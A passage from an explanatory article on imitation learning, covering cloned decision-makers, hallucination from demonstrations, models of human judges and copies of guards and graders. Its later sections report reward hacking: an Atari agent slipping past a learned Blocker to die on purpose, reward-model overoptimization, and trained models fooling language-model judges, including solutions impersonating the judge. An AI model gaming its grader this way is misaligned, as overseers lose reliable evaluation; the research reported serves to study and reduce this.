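The copy therefore becomes more likely to pull lever 1 after evidence against that lever. In Swamy and colleagues' experiment, the cloned copy kept pulling whichever lever it had tried first. After 2,000 pulls, it was right in only one run in five.

Interactive training, in which the teacher labels the copy's own runs, solves this problem. The data then includes the copy's wrong pulls, each followed by the teacher's correct choice, so the copy learns that its own past pulls are not evidence about the answer and relies on the signals instead. It matched the teacher wherever the signals carried any information. Cloning worked under only some conditions, and a small change in the accuracy of the teacher or the signals could make it succeed or fail. Cloning worked more often when the teacher made more mistakes, because the teacher's runs then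 looked more like the copy's.

Swamy and colleagues found a similar pattern with simulated robots that had to run at a hidden target speed. Cloned copies performed worse when given the last five time steps, but copies trained with DAgger did not.

Interactive training works like this only if the copy can recover from early mistakes and the hidden information becomes visible to it as it acts. In the two-door game, the copy gets that information only by looking, and the teacher never tells it to look.

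At the purchasing company, late deliveries might gradually reveal that a supplier is in trouble. But if the copy's inputs include past approvals, it could keep approving the supplier anyway. The manager approved only suppliers they trusted, so in the log an earlier approval is good evidence that a supplier is sound. If the copy approves a bad supplier once, it will treat its own approval as a reason to approve that supplier again.

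### Copying a better-informed expert or learning directly

Engineers who train robots in simulation often deliberately give the teacher more information than the copy. They first train a teacher that receives the robot's exact position and speed from the simulator, then train a copy to imitate it using only camera images. This tends to be faster than reinforcement learning from the images, but the copy has to imitate actions chosen using information it doesn't receive. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches.

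In their mathematical model, each image clearly identifies the robot's state except with a small probability, δ. If the robot's movements are fully predictable, a few clear images are usually enough to work out its state from then on. The loss from the information gap is then at most about a constant times δ, however long the run. (There is an additional loss if the copy remembers only a few images, but it shrinks rapidly as the number of images grows.)

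If the movements are random, earlier images may be of little help in identifying the current state, so the copy can misread it at any step. In the worst case, the chance that the copy acts differently from the teacher grows in proportion to δH. With a δ of 0.1%, about 63% of 1,000-step runs contain at least one unclear image.

Song and colleagues then trained a simulated two-legged walker, dog and humanoid. When the motors worked perfectly, copies trained with DAgger performed best on all three and learned faster than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning was competitive only on the easier tasks. When the researchers added random noise to the motors of the dog and the humanoid, reinforcement learning generally gained on the copies as the noise increased, and it outperformed them at higher noise levels. Letting the learner see more past images sometimes helped reinforcement learning but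 not the copies.

Teachers trained with more noise than the robot copying them would face produced better copies than teachers trained with the same amount. The improvement was large for the humanoid and modest for the dog. Song and colleagues suggest that teachers trained with more noise act more smoothly, meaning they do similar things in similar states, so the copy loses less when it confuses one state with another.

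They also measured how the outcome gap depends on the horizon, using runs of 50 to 450 steps. They scaled the rewards so that the maximum total was the same for every length. The behaviour-cloned copies still fell further behind their teachers in longer runs, and so did DAgger's copies, though by less. Foster and colleagues had found little such dependence in similar tasks, but their copies could see everything their teachers saw.

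Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of this dependence than a lack of data. An information gap is a form of misspecification, because no policy limited to the copy's observations can reproduce the teacher. The conclusion relies on comparing two separate studies, but it fits the theory of the three regimes, in which errors compound without limit only for misspecified copies.

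### Demonstrations that state facts the model does not know

Developers commonly train language models on example answers written by people, which is a form of behaviour cloning. The writers know facts that the model has not learned, and they usually cannot tell which facts those are. In his 2023 talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that training on their answers can teach models to *hallucinate*, or state falsehoods as fact.

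The news site The Decoder reported an example from Schulman in which the training data contains a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, along with the correct answer, "Solo". A model that already has this information learns to state information it has, while a model that has never come across the film learns to produce a plausible title with no way to tell whether it is right. If the person writing the answers instead says they don't know something that the model has information about, the model learns to withhold information.

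A well-informed teacher rarely needs to admit ignorance, just as they rarely need to look behind the doors. Schulman suggested adding examples that express uncertainty, but these don't teach a model when it is uncertain. He proposed reinforcement learning for that, because rewards for the model's own answers can reflect what it knows.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) introduced an experiment to test how new facts affect a model. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), the experiment found that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones, and that learning unfamiliar facts can make models hallucinate more about facts they already knew.

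In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the test. They trained a small model on 8,000 questions it could already answer reliably and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other questions it had answered reliably before training. Its accuracy rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they trained it only on familiar questions, its accuracy ended at 96%.

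Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether Schulman's mechanism explained the drop. If the model was learning to answer regardless of what it knew, any unfamiliar facts should do similar damage. They invented facts about places, giving some places realistic names and others random strings of characters. Facts about places with realistic names did more damage as their number grew, while even a million facts about places with random names did almost none. They conclude that the main cause is interference, meaning that learning about an invented city disturbs what the model has stored about similar real ones.

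This is good evidence that Schulman's mechanism is not the main cause of the lost knowledge. But his argument also covers questions the model could never answer, where it might invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance. Kaplan and colleagues counted only wrong answers to questions the model had previously got right, so their results leave that part of the argument largely untested.

Adding a penalty for moving away from the predictions of an earlier version of the model reduced the loss in accuracy from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Updating only the model's attention layers, which move information between words, also worked when the new facts were not needed. The model then learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and its accuracy on the test questions stayed at 93%.

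Developers can also choose demonstrations that match the information the model already has. When the model writes the demonstrations itself, the teacher has no information that the copy lacks. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that training a model on its own text, keeping only what the model judged to be true, often made it more accurate than training it on verified facts.

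## How can a copy do better than the person it was trained on?

Suppose the purchasing manager approves a rush order on Monday and blocks an identical one on Friday, after a long week. One of those answers must be worse than the other. A copy that learns the manager's usual answer and gives it every day avoids some of these mistakes.

Psychologists studied this effect with simple formulas instead of neural networks. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) describes a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates from phone interviews how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. Researchers could fit a formula to these estimates, since the psychologist seldom finds out what happened afterwards and there are too few known outcomes to use instead. They would code the facts of each call, such as past attempts and access to a weapon, and find the weights that best reproduce the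 estimates. Psychologists call this *bootstrapping*, which means something different in statistics.

The formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, whereas boredom, fatigue and illness make the psychologist inconsistent. But the formula loses any skill that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg asked whether the gain from consistency is larger than this loss.

### The lens model

The *lens model* treats a person's judgement and the true outcome as two quantities that both depend on the same cues. It uses four correlations, each of which would be 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship:

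- Rₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome from the cues.
- Rₛ is how well a linear formula predicts the judge from the same cues. It is low if the judge is inconsistent or combines the cues in a way that a weighted sum can't capture.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas. It is high if the judge weights the cues much as the best formula does.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. (It is unrelated to the coverage factor C in the theory of compounding error.) It is positive if the judge tends to be right when departing from their own formula.

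To find the judge's accuracy, we can put judgements and outcomes on a standard scale and split each into a part that its formula predicts and a remainder. The predicted part of the judgement has size Rₛ and the remainder has size √(1 − Rₛ²). For the outcome, the sizes are Rₑ and √(1 − Rₑ²). Fitting a formula by least squares leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with both formulas. So the two predicted parts correlate only with each other, as do the two remainders, and the judge's accuracy is

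rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

The model of the judge is the predicted part alone, so its accuracy is G·Rₑ. Subtracting rₐ gives the model's advantage:

Δ = G·Rₑ(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

The first term is what the model gains by being consistent, and the second is what it loses by leaving out the judge's useful departures from the formula. If Rₛ is 1, both terms are zero because the judge follows the formula exactly.

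Goldberg applied this to 29 clinical psychologists who had judged 861 psychiatric patients. For each patient, they saw 11 scores from a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered more than any single score. If they were right, a formula that only adds up scores should have done badly.

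For the typical clinician, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The model therefore gained 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 ≈ 0.072 from consistency and lost 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 ≈ 0.045, a net gain of about 0.03. The typical clinician's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the patients' diagnoses, and the typical model's at 0.31.

The improvement is small but consistent. The model did better than the clinician in 25 of 29 cases, and in the other four it scored lower by 0.01 or less. When Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the patients and compared it with the clinician on the rest, the model still did better in 21 cases.

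The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and the model did not do better than the clinicians in every group. In one group of 181 patients, the typical clinician scored 0.20 and the model 0.13. C was 0.19 in that group, so the clinicians' departures from their formulas contained real information.

### Why averaging removes the advantage

Goldberg also averaged the 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient. These averages scored 0.35, better than the typical model, while a model of the averages scored 0.33.

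Averaging the 29 clinicians' judgements into a composite cancels out most lapses of attention, because when one clinician has a lapse, the other 28 usually don't. A formula therefore predicts the composite much better than it predicts one clinician (Rₛ rises to 0.89). The model has little inconsistency left to remove, so its gain from removing it falls to about 0.036. With less noise, any sound judgement that the clinicians share but a weighted sum can't express becomes easier to detect. C rises to 0.13, and the model loses about 0.052 by ignoring this shared judgement.

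Averaging and modelling thus remove much the same errors, so doing both is little better than doing either one. But averaging takes 29 clinicians for every new patient, while the model of the composite, once built, needs none and is nearly as accurate.

### Results from 52 tasks

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies of 52 tasks, with 1,110 models of individual judges. The tasks ranged from assessing heart disease to forecasting rain. On average, the models' correlation with the truth was 0.07 higher than the judges' (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13).

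Their results for individual tasks show the model ahead in 35, level in 6 and behind in 11, although in the text they count only 10 tasks in which it was not superior. The model fell furthest behind, by 0.14 to 0.19, when clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from an inkblot test. It also did worse than managers predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed and polygraph examiners judging who was lying.

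The largest gains, 0.73 and 0.67, come from one study in which eight students predicted other students' scores on an attitude questionnaire. Without these two results, the average falls to about 0.06.

Models gained 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the interval for experts included zero. This difference may not mean that experts have less noise to remove, because the order reversed when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and similar problems in a subset of 44 tasks. The average gain rose to 0.23, with 0.22 for experts and 0.17 for novices. Only one of the studies gave novices and experts the same tasks, which were weather forecasts, and in that study the models and forecasters did equally well.

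### Was the judge's skill captured at all?

A model of a judge might outperform the judge because it consistently applies sound principles that the judge applies erratically. But any consistent formula might do as well as the model. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes describes a test of this possibility that he devised with a colleague, Corrigan.

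They put all the cues for a task on the same scale, used prior knowledge to decide whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction, and chose the size of each weight at random. They built 10,000 formulas this way for each of five tasks, and also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the predictions' average correlations with the truth.

| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
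|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Assigned values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Models with random weights did at least as well as the judges on every task, and about as well as the models of the judges. Models with equal weights beat the models of the judges on every task.

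The exact weights matter little because formulas that weight each cue in the same direction give similar scores. If X and Y are uncorrelated cues on the same scale, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8, even though each formula gives double weight to a different cue. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.93.

In Goldberg's data, the clinicians' own weights contributed little because they were barely closer to the best weights than random weights were. A formula's accuracy is G·Rₑ, so its G is its accuracy divided by Rₑ. G is about 0.65 (0.30/0.46) for random weights and 0.68 for the clinicians' models.

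So the models learned very little from the judges beyond whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which cues to look at but bad at combining them. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict survival time, but a formula fitted to the survival times did predict it from the features the doctors had recorded. Copying the doctors' ratings would not have helped. Kaufmann and Wittmann list a difference of −0.01 between the doctors and the models of them on this task.

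Dawes's results concern tasks with a few numerical cues, each of which consistently raises or lowers the expected outcome. The judges also had only the coded information that the formulas used. Driving a car or flying a plane is harder to reduce to such a formula. But the purchasing company could easily compare its copy with a rule that counts warning signs, such as a new supplier or a doubled price. If the rule's decisions are as good as the copy's, the 48,000 logged decisions have added little to the list of warning signs.

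### The clean-up effect

Researchers who trained programs to copy people's control skills saw a similar improvement and called it the *clean-up effect*. Michie and Camacho report that it first appeared in pole balancing, and that their later autopilots flew a simulated F-16 fighter with tighter control than the pilot they were trained to imitate.

Bain and Sammut attribute the copy's better performance to the way their program learned. A pilot's log contains many spurious actions, including corrections needed only because the pilot's attention had wandered. The program learned a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions leading to an action, and then pruned branches that rested on too few examples. Pruning seems to have removed the spurious actions, and the copy flew very smoothly.

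However, Bain and Sammut also used test flights in the simulator to choose the clone. They pruned it more and more heavily until it could no longer control the plane, then kept the simplest version that could. The test flights provided information that the pilot's log doesn't contain, so the clone was not a product of imitation alone.

Camacho and Brazdil (2001) measured the effect in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*. One of the researchers flew 90 level left turns in an F-16 simulator, and a program learned from half of them. The table shows the average deviation from the target on the other half.

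| | Altitude (feet) | Climb rate (feet per minute) | Bank angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 21 | 194 | 0.71 |
| Clone | 14 | 104 | 0.4 |

Yet this clone predicted the pilot poorly. On held-out data, its predictions of whether the pilot would adjust a control at all were wrong about 37% of the time. Many of the pilot's adjustments presumably made little difference to the flight, or made it worse.

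Another clone, built from logical rules, predicted the pilot's actions on held-out data slightly better than the cleaned-up copy did, but Camacho and Brazdil could not get it to complete the missions. It used linear equations to decide how far to move the controls, and in unfamiliar situations these could produce extreme movements.

The design of the successful clones also helped. Camacho and Brazdil had them respond to deviations from a goal, such as a target altitude, by first deciding whether to make a correction and then how large it should be. Earlier clones, which mapped each situation directly to a control position, were much less robust. Suc and Bratko, in *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, likewise report that learning such a direct mapping often produces brittle controllers.

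Container cranes are an attractive case for cloning because their loads swing on ropes, which makes them hard to control by standard theory, and because, as Sammut notes, some operators do much better than others and better than automated systems. Bratko reports that researchers occasionally saw the clean-up effect in every kind of task they had studied, including cranes, but he gives no figures for cranes. In the same review, he warns that a given set of recordings may not yield a working clone, and that working clones often fail when the task changes.

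In *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023) collected about 470 attempts at three aerobatic manoeuvres by 25 amateurs in a flight simulator. They scored every attempt and trained neural networks on all of them or on the best 90%, 75% or 60%. The best network for the Split-S, a half roll followed by a downward half loop, flew the manoeuvre five times, and four of those flights ranked with the top quarter of the human attempts.

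That network had learned from only the best 90% of attempts, so part of its advantage came from the scoring rather than imitation. Being more selective did not always help. For another manoeuvre, the network trained on the best 60% flew most accurately, but it started the manoeuvre only at close to 200 knots, although 140 was enough and the plane's top speed was 240.

### Learning from many players at once

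Goldberg averaged his clinicians' judgments before modelling them. A neural network trained on many people's decisions can do something similar without anyone computing an average. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with chess, and defines "transcendence" as a model outperforming every expert who produced its training data.

They begin by proving that exact imitation can't achieve this in a simple setting. Suppose k experts are equally likely to have supplied the answer in any situation. With unlimited data, a model that imitates them exactly gives each answer as often as they do on average. If rᵢ is the average reward of expert i, the copy's average reward is

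(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ)/k,

which cannot be higher than the reward of the best expert.

The result changes if the model favours its most probable answers. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature 1, the model chooses each option with the probability it has learned. As the temperature approaches 0, it chooses the most probable option almost every time, which amounts to a majority vote among its teachers.

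Suppose three chess players face the same three positions. Each player blunders in a different position and finds the best move in the other two, so each is right two-thirds of the time. An exact copy of the group plays each move as often as the group does, so it is also right two-thirds of the time. But in every position, two of the three players choose the best move, so a copy that always plays the most common move is always right.

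The same reasoning applies to a single teacher who knows the right answer but sometimes picks an answer at random. Michie and Chambers's pole-balancing program already took the person's most common choice every time, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 0.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small language models on chess games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given a view of the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against a standard chess program at three levels of strength.

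At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent normally scores about 95% against them. At a temperature of 1, neither model surpassed its teachers. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its teachers at any temperature.

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took positions from 100 games and used the chess program to compare moves made at low temperature with moves sampled at a temperature of 1. The low-temperature moves raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, which adds up over a game of about 38 moves. Lowering the temperature made little difference in many positions but added more than 5 points in some. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably and then blunder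 at an important moment, each in their own way.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model's teachers were too much alike. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player may be more than random mistakes. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in the dataset of players up to 1500 were less varied than those in the other two datasets. But most positions after the opening occur only once, so this measure leaves out much of the game. The two successful models also ended at about the same rating, so perhaps a network of this size can't play much better than that without seeing the board.

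Zhang and colleagues point out that they have no evidence of their models finding solutions that a human expert could not have found. The best moves were already in the data, and the model only played them more reliably.

### Selecting and combining what teachers know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can do better than the people it was trained on. In *skill denoising*, the model removes its teachers' errors. In *skill selection*, it learns each subject from the people who know it best. In *skill generalization*, it combines what its teachers know to answer questions that none of them could.

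The researchers tested all three with a network of facts about fictional people and places. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs stating their beliefs, some of which were false, and the researchers trained a language model on these paragraphs.

In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and made errors on the rest independently of the other experts. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer was usually the most common even though most experts got it wrong. At a temperature of 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

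Selection requires people to write mainly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right about their own field and wrong about the other's. If both write equally about both fields, an exact copy is right half the time, as they are. If each writes only about their own field, an exact copy is right about both fields, which makes it more accurate than either teacher. This is consistent with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which assumes every teacher is equally likely to answer any question. In experiments where each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about those, models trained on enough experts were almost perfectly accurate.

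Companies often divide work in this way. If one purchasing manager handles couriers and another handles software licences, a copy trained on both managers' logs could handle either kind of request better than the manager who doesn't normally see it.

Generalization was the hardest. The model had to combine two facts that no single expert knew together, such as who wrote a book and where that author was born. It had learned nearly all the individual facts and had trained on 80,000 two-step facts that each fell within a single expert's knowledge. It still answered only 34% of the new combinations correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Stating the individual facts in more varied wording raised this to 37%. Having the model write down the intermediate answer first raised it above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization into selection, because some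 expert knew the answer to each step.

### Errors that do not wash out

All the methods that remove errors depend on the mistakes differing. If two of the three chess players make the same blunder in some position, an exact copy makes it two-thirds of the time and a low-temperature copy makes it every time.

Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned in 1965 that if judges share a misconception about how much a piece of information is worth, a model of them will reproduce it. His data support this. Averaging the judgments of 29 clinicians removed much of their inconsistency and raised Rₛ from 0.77 to 0.89. But G, which measures how well they weighted the scores, rose only from 0.68 to 0.72. A formula with the best weights would have scored 0.46, while the model of the averaged judgments scored 0.33. The clinicians largely shared the remaining error, and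 neither averaging nor modelling could remove it without information about the patients' real diagnoses.

It can also be hard to tell from a log which variation is error. A manager who approves seven in ten rush orders may be inconsistent, or may know from phone calls which three are unnecessary. In the second case, a copy that approves all ten makes three mistakes that the manager avoided. Some randomness is also deliberate. If the manager picks one order in 20 at random for a closer check, a copy that always takes the most common action never checks any.

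A single teacher's careless mistakes can also all be in the same direction. Suppose the manager would block a certain kind of overpriced order after reading it, but reads only 40% of these orders and approves the rest unread. The log shows that 60% were approved. An exact copy would approve them at the same rate, while a copy that always gives the most probable answer would approve all of them.

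## What goes wrong when the copy replaces a person who guards or grades another system?

Guards and graders often oversee a system that is still learning. Training then rewards that system for whatever the copy wrongly approves or scores too highly, so the cases the copy gets wrong become more common.

Suppose the purchasing copy wrongly approves 1% of the orders that the manager would have blocked, all from suppliers whose names closely resemble a trusted supplier's. If the copy's answers don't affect what the purchasing software proposes, about one bad order in 100 gets through. But suppose the company trains the software by rewarding it for every approved order. The only bad orders that earn a reward are those with lookalike names, so the software gradually learns to propose those instead of other bad orders. Eventually almost every bad order it proposes could get through, even though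 the copy and its held-out error have not changed.

### Copying a person who blocks dangerous moves

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, replaced a human guard with a copy while the guarded system was still learning. Programs that learn by reinforcement normally have to make a mistake before they can learn to avoid it. The researchers wanted a program to learn three Atari video games without a single catastrophe, even at the start. Their method had three stages:

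1. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watches a slowed-down game. Whenever the program proposes a catastrophic move, the person substitutes a safe one and the program receives a penalty.
2. The researchers train an image classifier, the "Blocker", to predict which moves the person would block.
3. The person leaves, and the Blocker guards the program for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose an event in each game to treat as one. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner losing a life on the first level. A last-moment correction could prevent any of these, so the person only had to recognise danger, not play well.

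Without a guard, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers used it to guard other programs, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, deaths continued but fell from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000.

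The researchers also tried penalizing catastrophic moves without blocking them. Programs trained this way caused far fewer catastrophes than unguarded ones but never stopped causing them completely. In Pong, this was because a program that avoided the forbidden zone no longer received the penalty, and further training could erase what it had learned. Even after a program had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. A guard is therefore still needed after a program appears to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

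#### How the learner got past the guard

In Road Runner, a player who dies at the right moment goes back to repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. Learning programs often find this loophole, which lets them score more by dying. The Blocker was supposed to prevent these deaths.

An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, and deaths were rare for most of the run. After 16 million frames, the program learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to catch it. The Blocker did not react, presumably because that position looked unlike its training images, and deaths rose almost to the level of an unguarded program. Anyone who had tested the Blocker before that point would have thought it nearly reliable.

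The researchers then reviewed the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels, and trained it again. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Part of the Blocker's weakness had therefore come from the human guards' mistakes, which it had learned to imitate.

#### Missed dangers and false alarms

The Blocker gives each proposed move a score between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous moves but also blocks more harmless ones. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the program can learn the game.

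The purchasing company faces the same choice. Suppose 60 of the 6,000 orders in a quarter are forged invoices that would cost $5,000 each, and wrongly blocking a good order costs $10.

| Threshold | Forgeries paid | Good orders blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 60 | $30,600 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 900 | $14,000 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 3,000 | $30,000 |

The middle threshold is cheapest as long as the mix of orders stays the same. If the software is learning, even a single type of forgery that scores below 0.1 could become common, and more than one forgery would then be paid.

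#### Why safer programs need more supervision

Training a Blocker requires examples of attempted catastrophes, and the person has to watch everything in between. The time this takes is

time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per frame and saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 frames. 120 examples were enough, and collecting them at that rate takes a little over four hours. But a program that had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone tried to enter it only about once in 100,000 frames, so collecting 120 examples from it would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which a program might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year of watching.

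The safer a program already is, the longer it takes to train its guard. When catastrophes are rare, it is also harder to prove that the guard's failure rate is low enough. Saunders and colleagues suggest using programs that seek out catastrophes early, while a person is still there to block them. They also suggest calling the person back only when the program approaches an unfamiliar situation, but then the system that detects such situations must never miss a new danger.

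### Turning human comparisons into a score

A copy of a grader has a similar weakness. To improve a language model's answers, developers often ask people which of two answers is better, because this is easier than scoring each one. They then train a *reward model* on these comparisons and use its scores to train the language model.

The usual method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, which Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also use. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

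1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose raters compare two draft emails, and the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. If raters pick A seven times in ten, the best fit is for A to score ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than B.

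Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. The comparisons also provide little information about kinds of answers that no rater has seen. The reward model still scores these answers, and training will lead a language model to the ones that score well.

### Why training on the score first helps and then hurts

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this effect on reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Checking results with people would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and used the gold one to check whether the answers had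 really improved.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. As optimisation went on, the small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers call the harmful part *overoptimization*. (Others call it *reward hacking*, especially when a model learns to exploit a particular flaw in its grader.)

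Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. The gold score, measured from its starting level, closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The initial benefit depends on α, and β determines how soon the benefit disappears. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β.

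If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak is reached by choosing from about 147 answers, which improves the gold score by 1 point. Choosing from 60,000 improves it by only 0.66 points, so the company would pay for about 400 times as many answers and get a worse one. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

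They describe two main reasons why the scores diverge, one of which is noise. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then only 2 points better on average, because error accounts for half of the difference. But this kind of noise can't explain the fall in true quality, since a higher score still means a better answer on average.

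The other reason is distribution shift. For example, if longer answers were always better among those the raters compared, the reward model learns to favour length. Training then produces answers far longer than any the raters saw, where extra length no longer helps or makes the answer worse. Gao and colleagues think failures like this cause most of the fall.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful for longer. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but overoptimised by about the same amount.

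Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons.

### Do larger judges, or judges that reason, help?

Many developers now use a *language-model judge*, a language model that reads an answer and gives it a mark or a written verdict. Some judges decide immediately, and others write out their reasoning first.

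*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small language models on school mathematics problems, rewarding them when a judge that did not have the correct answer marked theirs as right. The table shows the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters after 150 training steps, tested on problems it had not trained on.

| Judge (parameters) | Answers correct, before → after | Answers accepted, before → after |
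|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (1 billion) | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |

Within each model family, training fooled the larger judge less. But judges of about the same size from different families differed widely, so size is only a rough guide. No judge's rewards clearly improved the small model's accuracy. That model may have had little to gain, since rewarding it for correct answers didn't detectably improve it either. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did improve by 5.4 percentage points when Wang rewarded correct answers, but not when a judge supplied the reward.

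Most of the wrong answers that judges accepted looked like ordinary solutions. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a solution to a problem about drawings that was correct until the last line, where the trained model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report cruder tricks from a much stronger model. At Google DeepMind, they trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model's reward rose while its accuracy fell. By 30% through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or another participant. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

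When the researchers weakened the judge further, the model learned to fool it sooner. They describe the problem as worst when the judge is weaker than the model it grades. Wang used two comparisons chosen in advance to test whether the judge's lead over the graded model determines how soon the model fools it. In both, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner. But Wang's 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the lead from the effect of the judge's own ability, and in almost all of them the judge was at least as large as the model it graded.

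#### The trouble with better test scores

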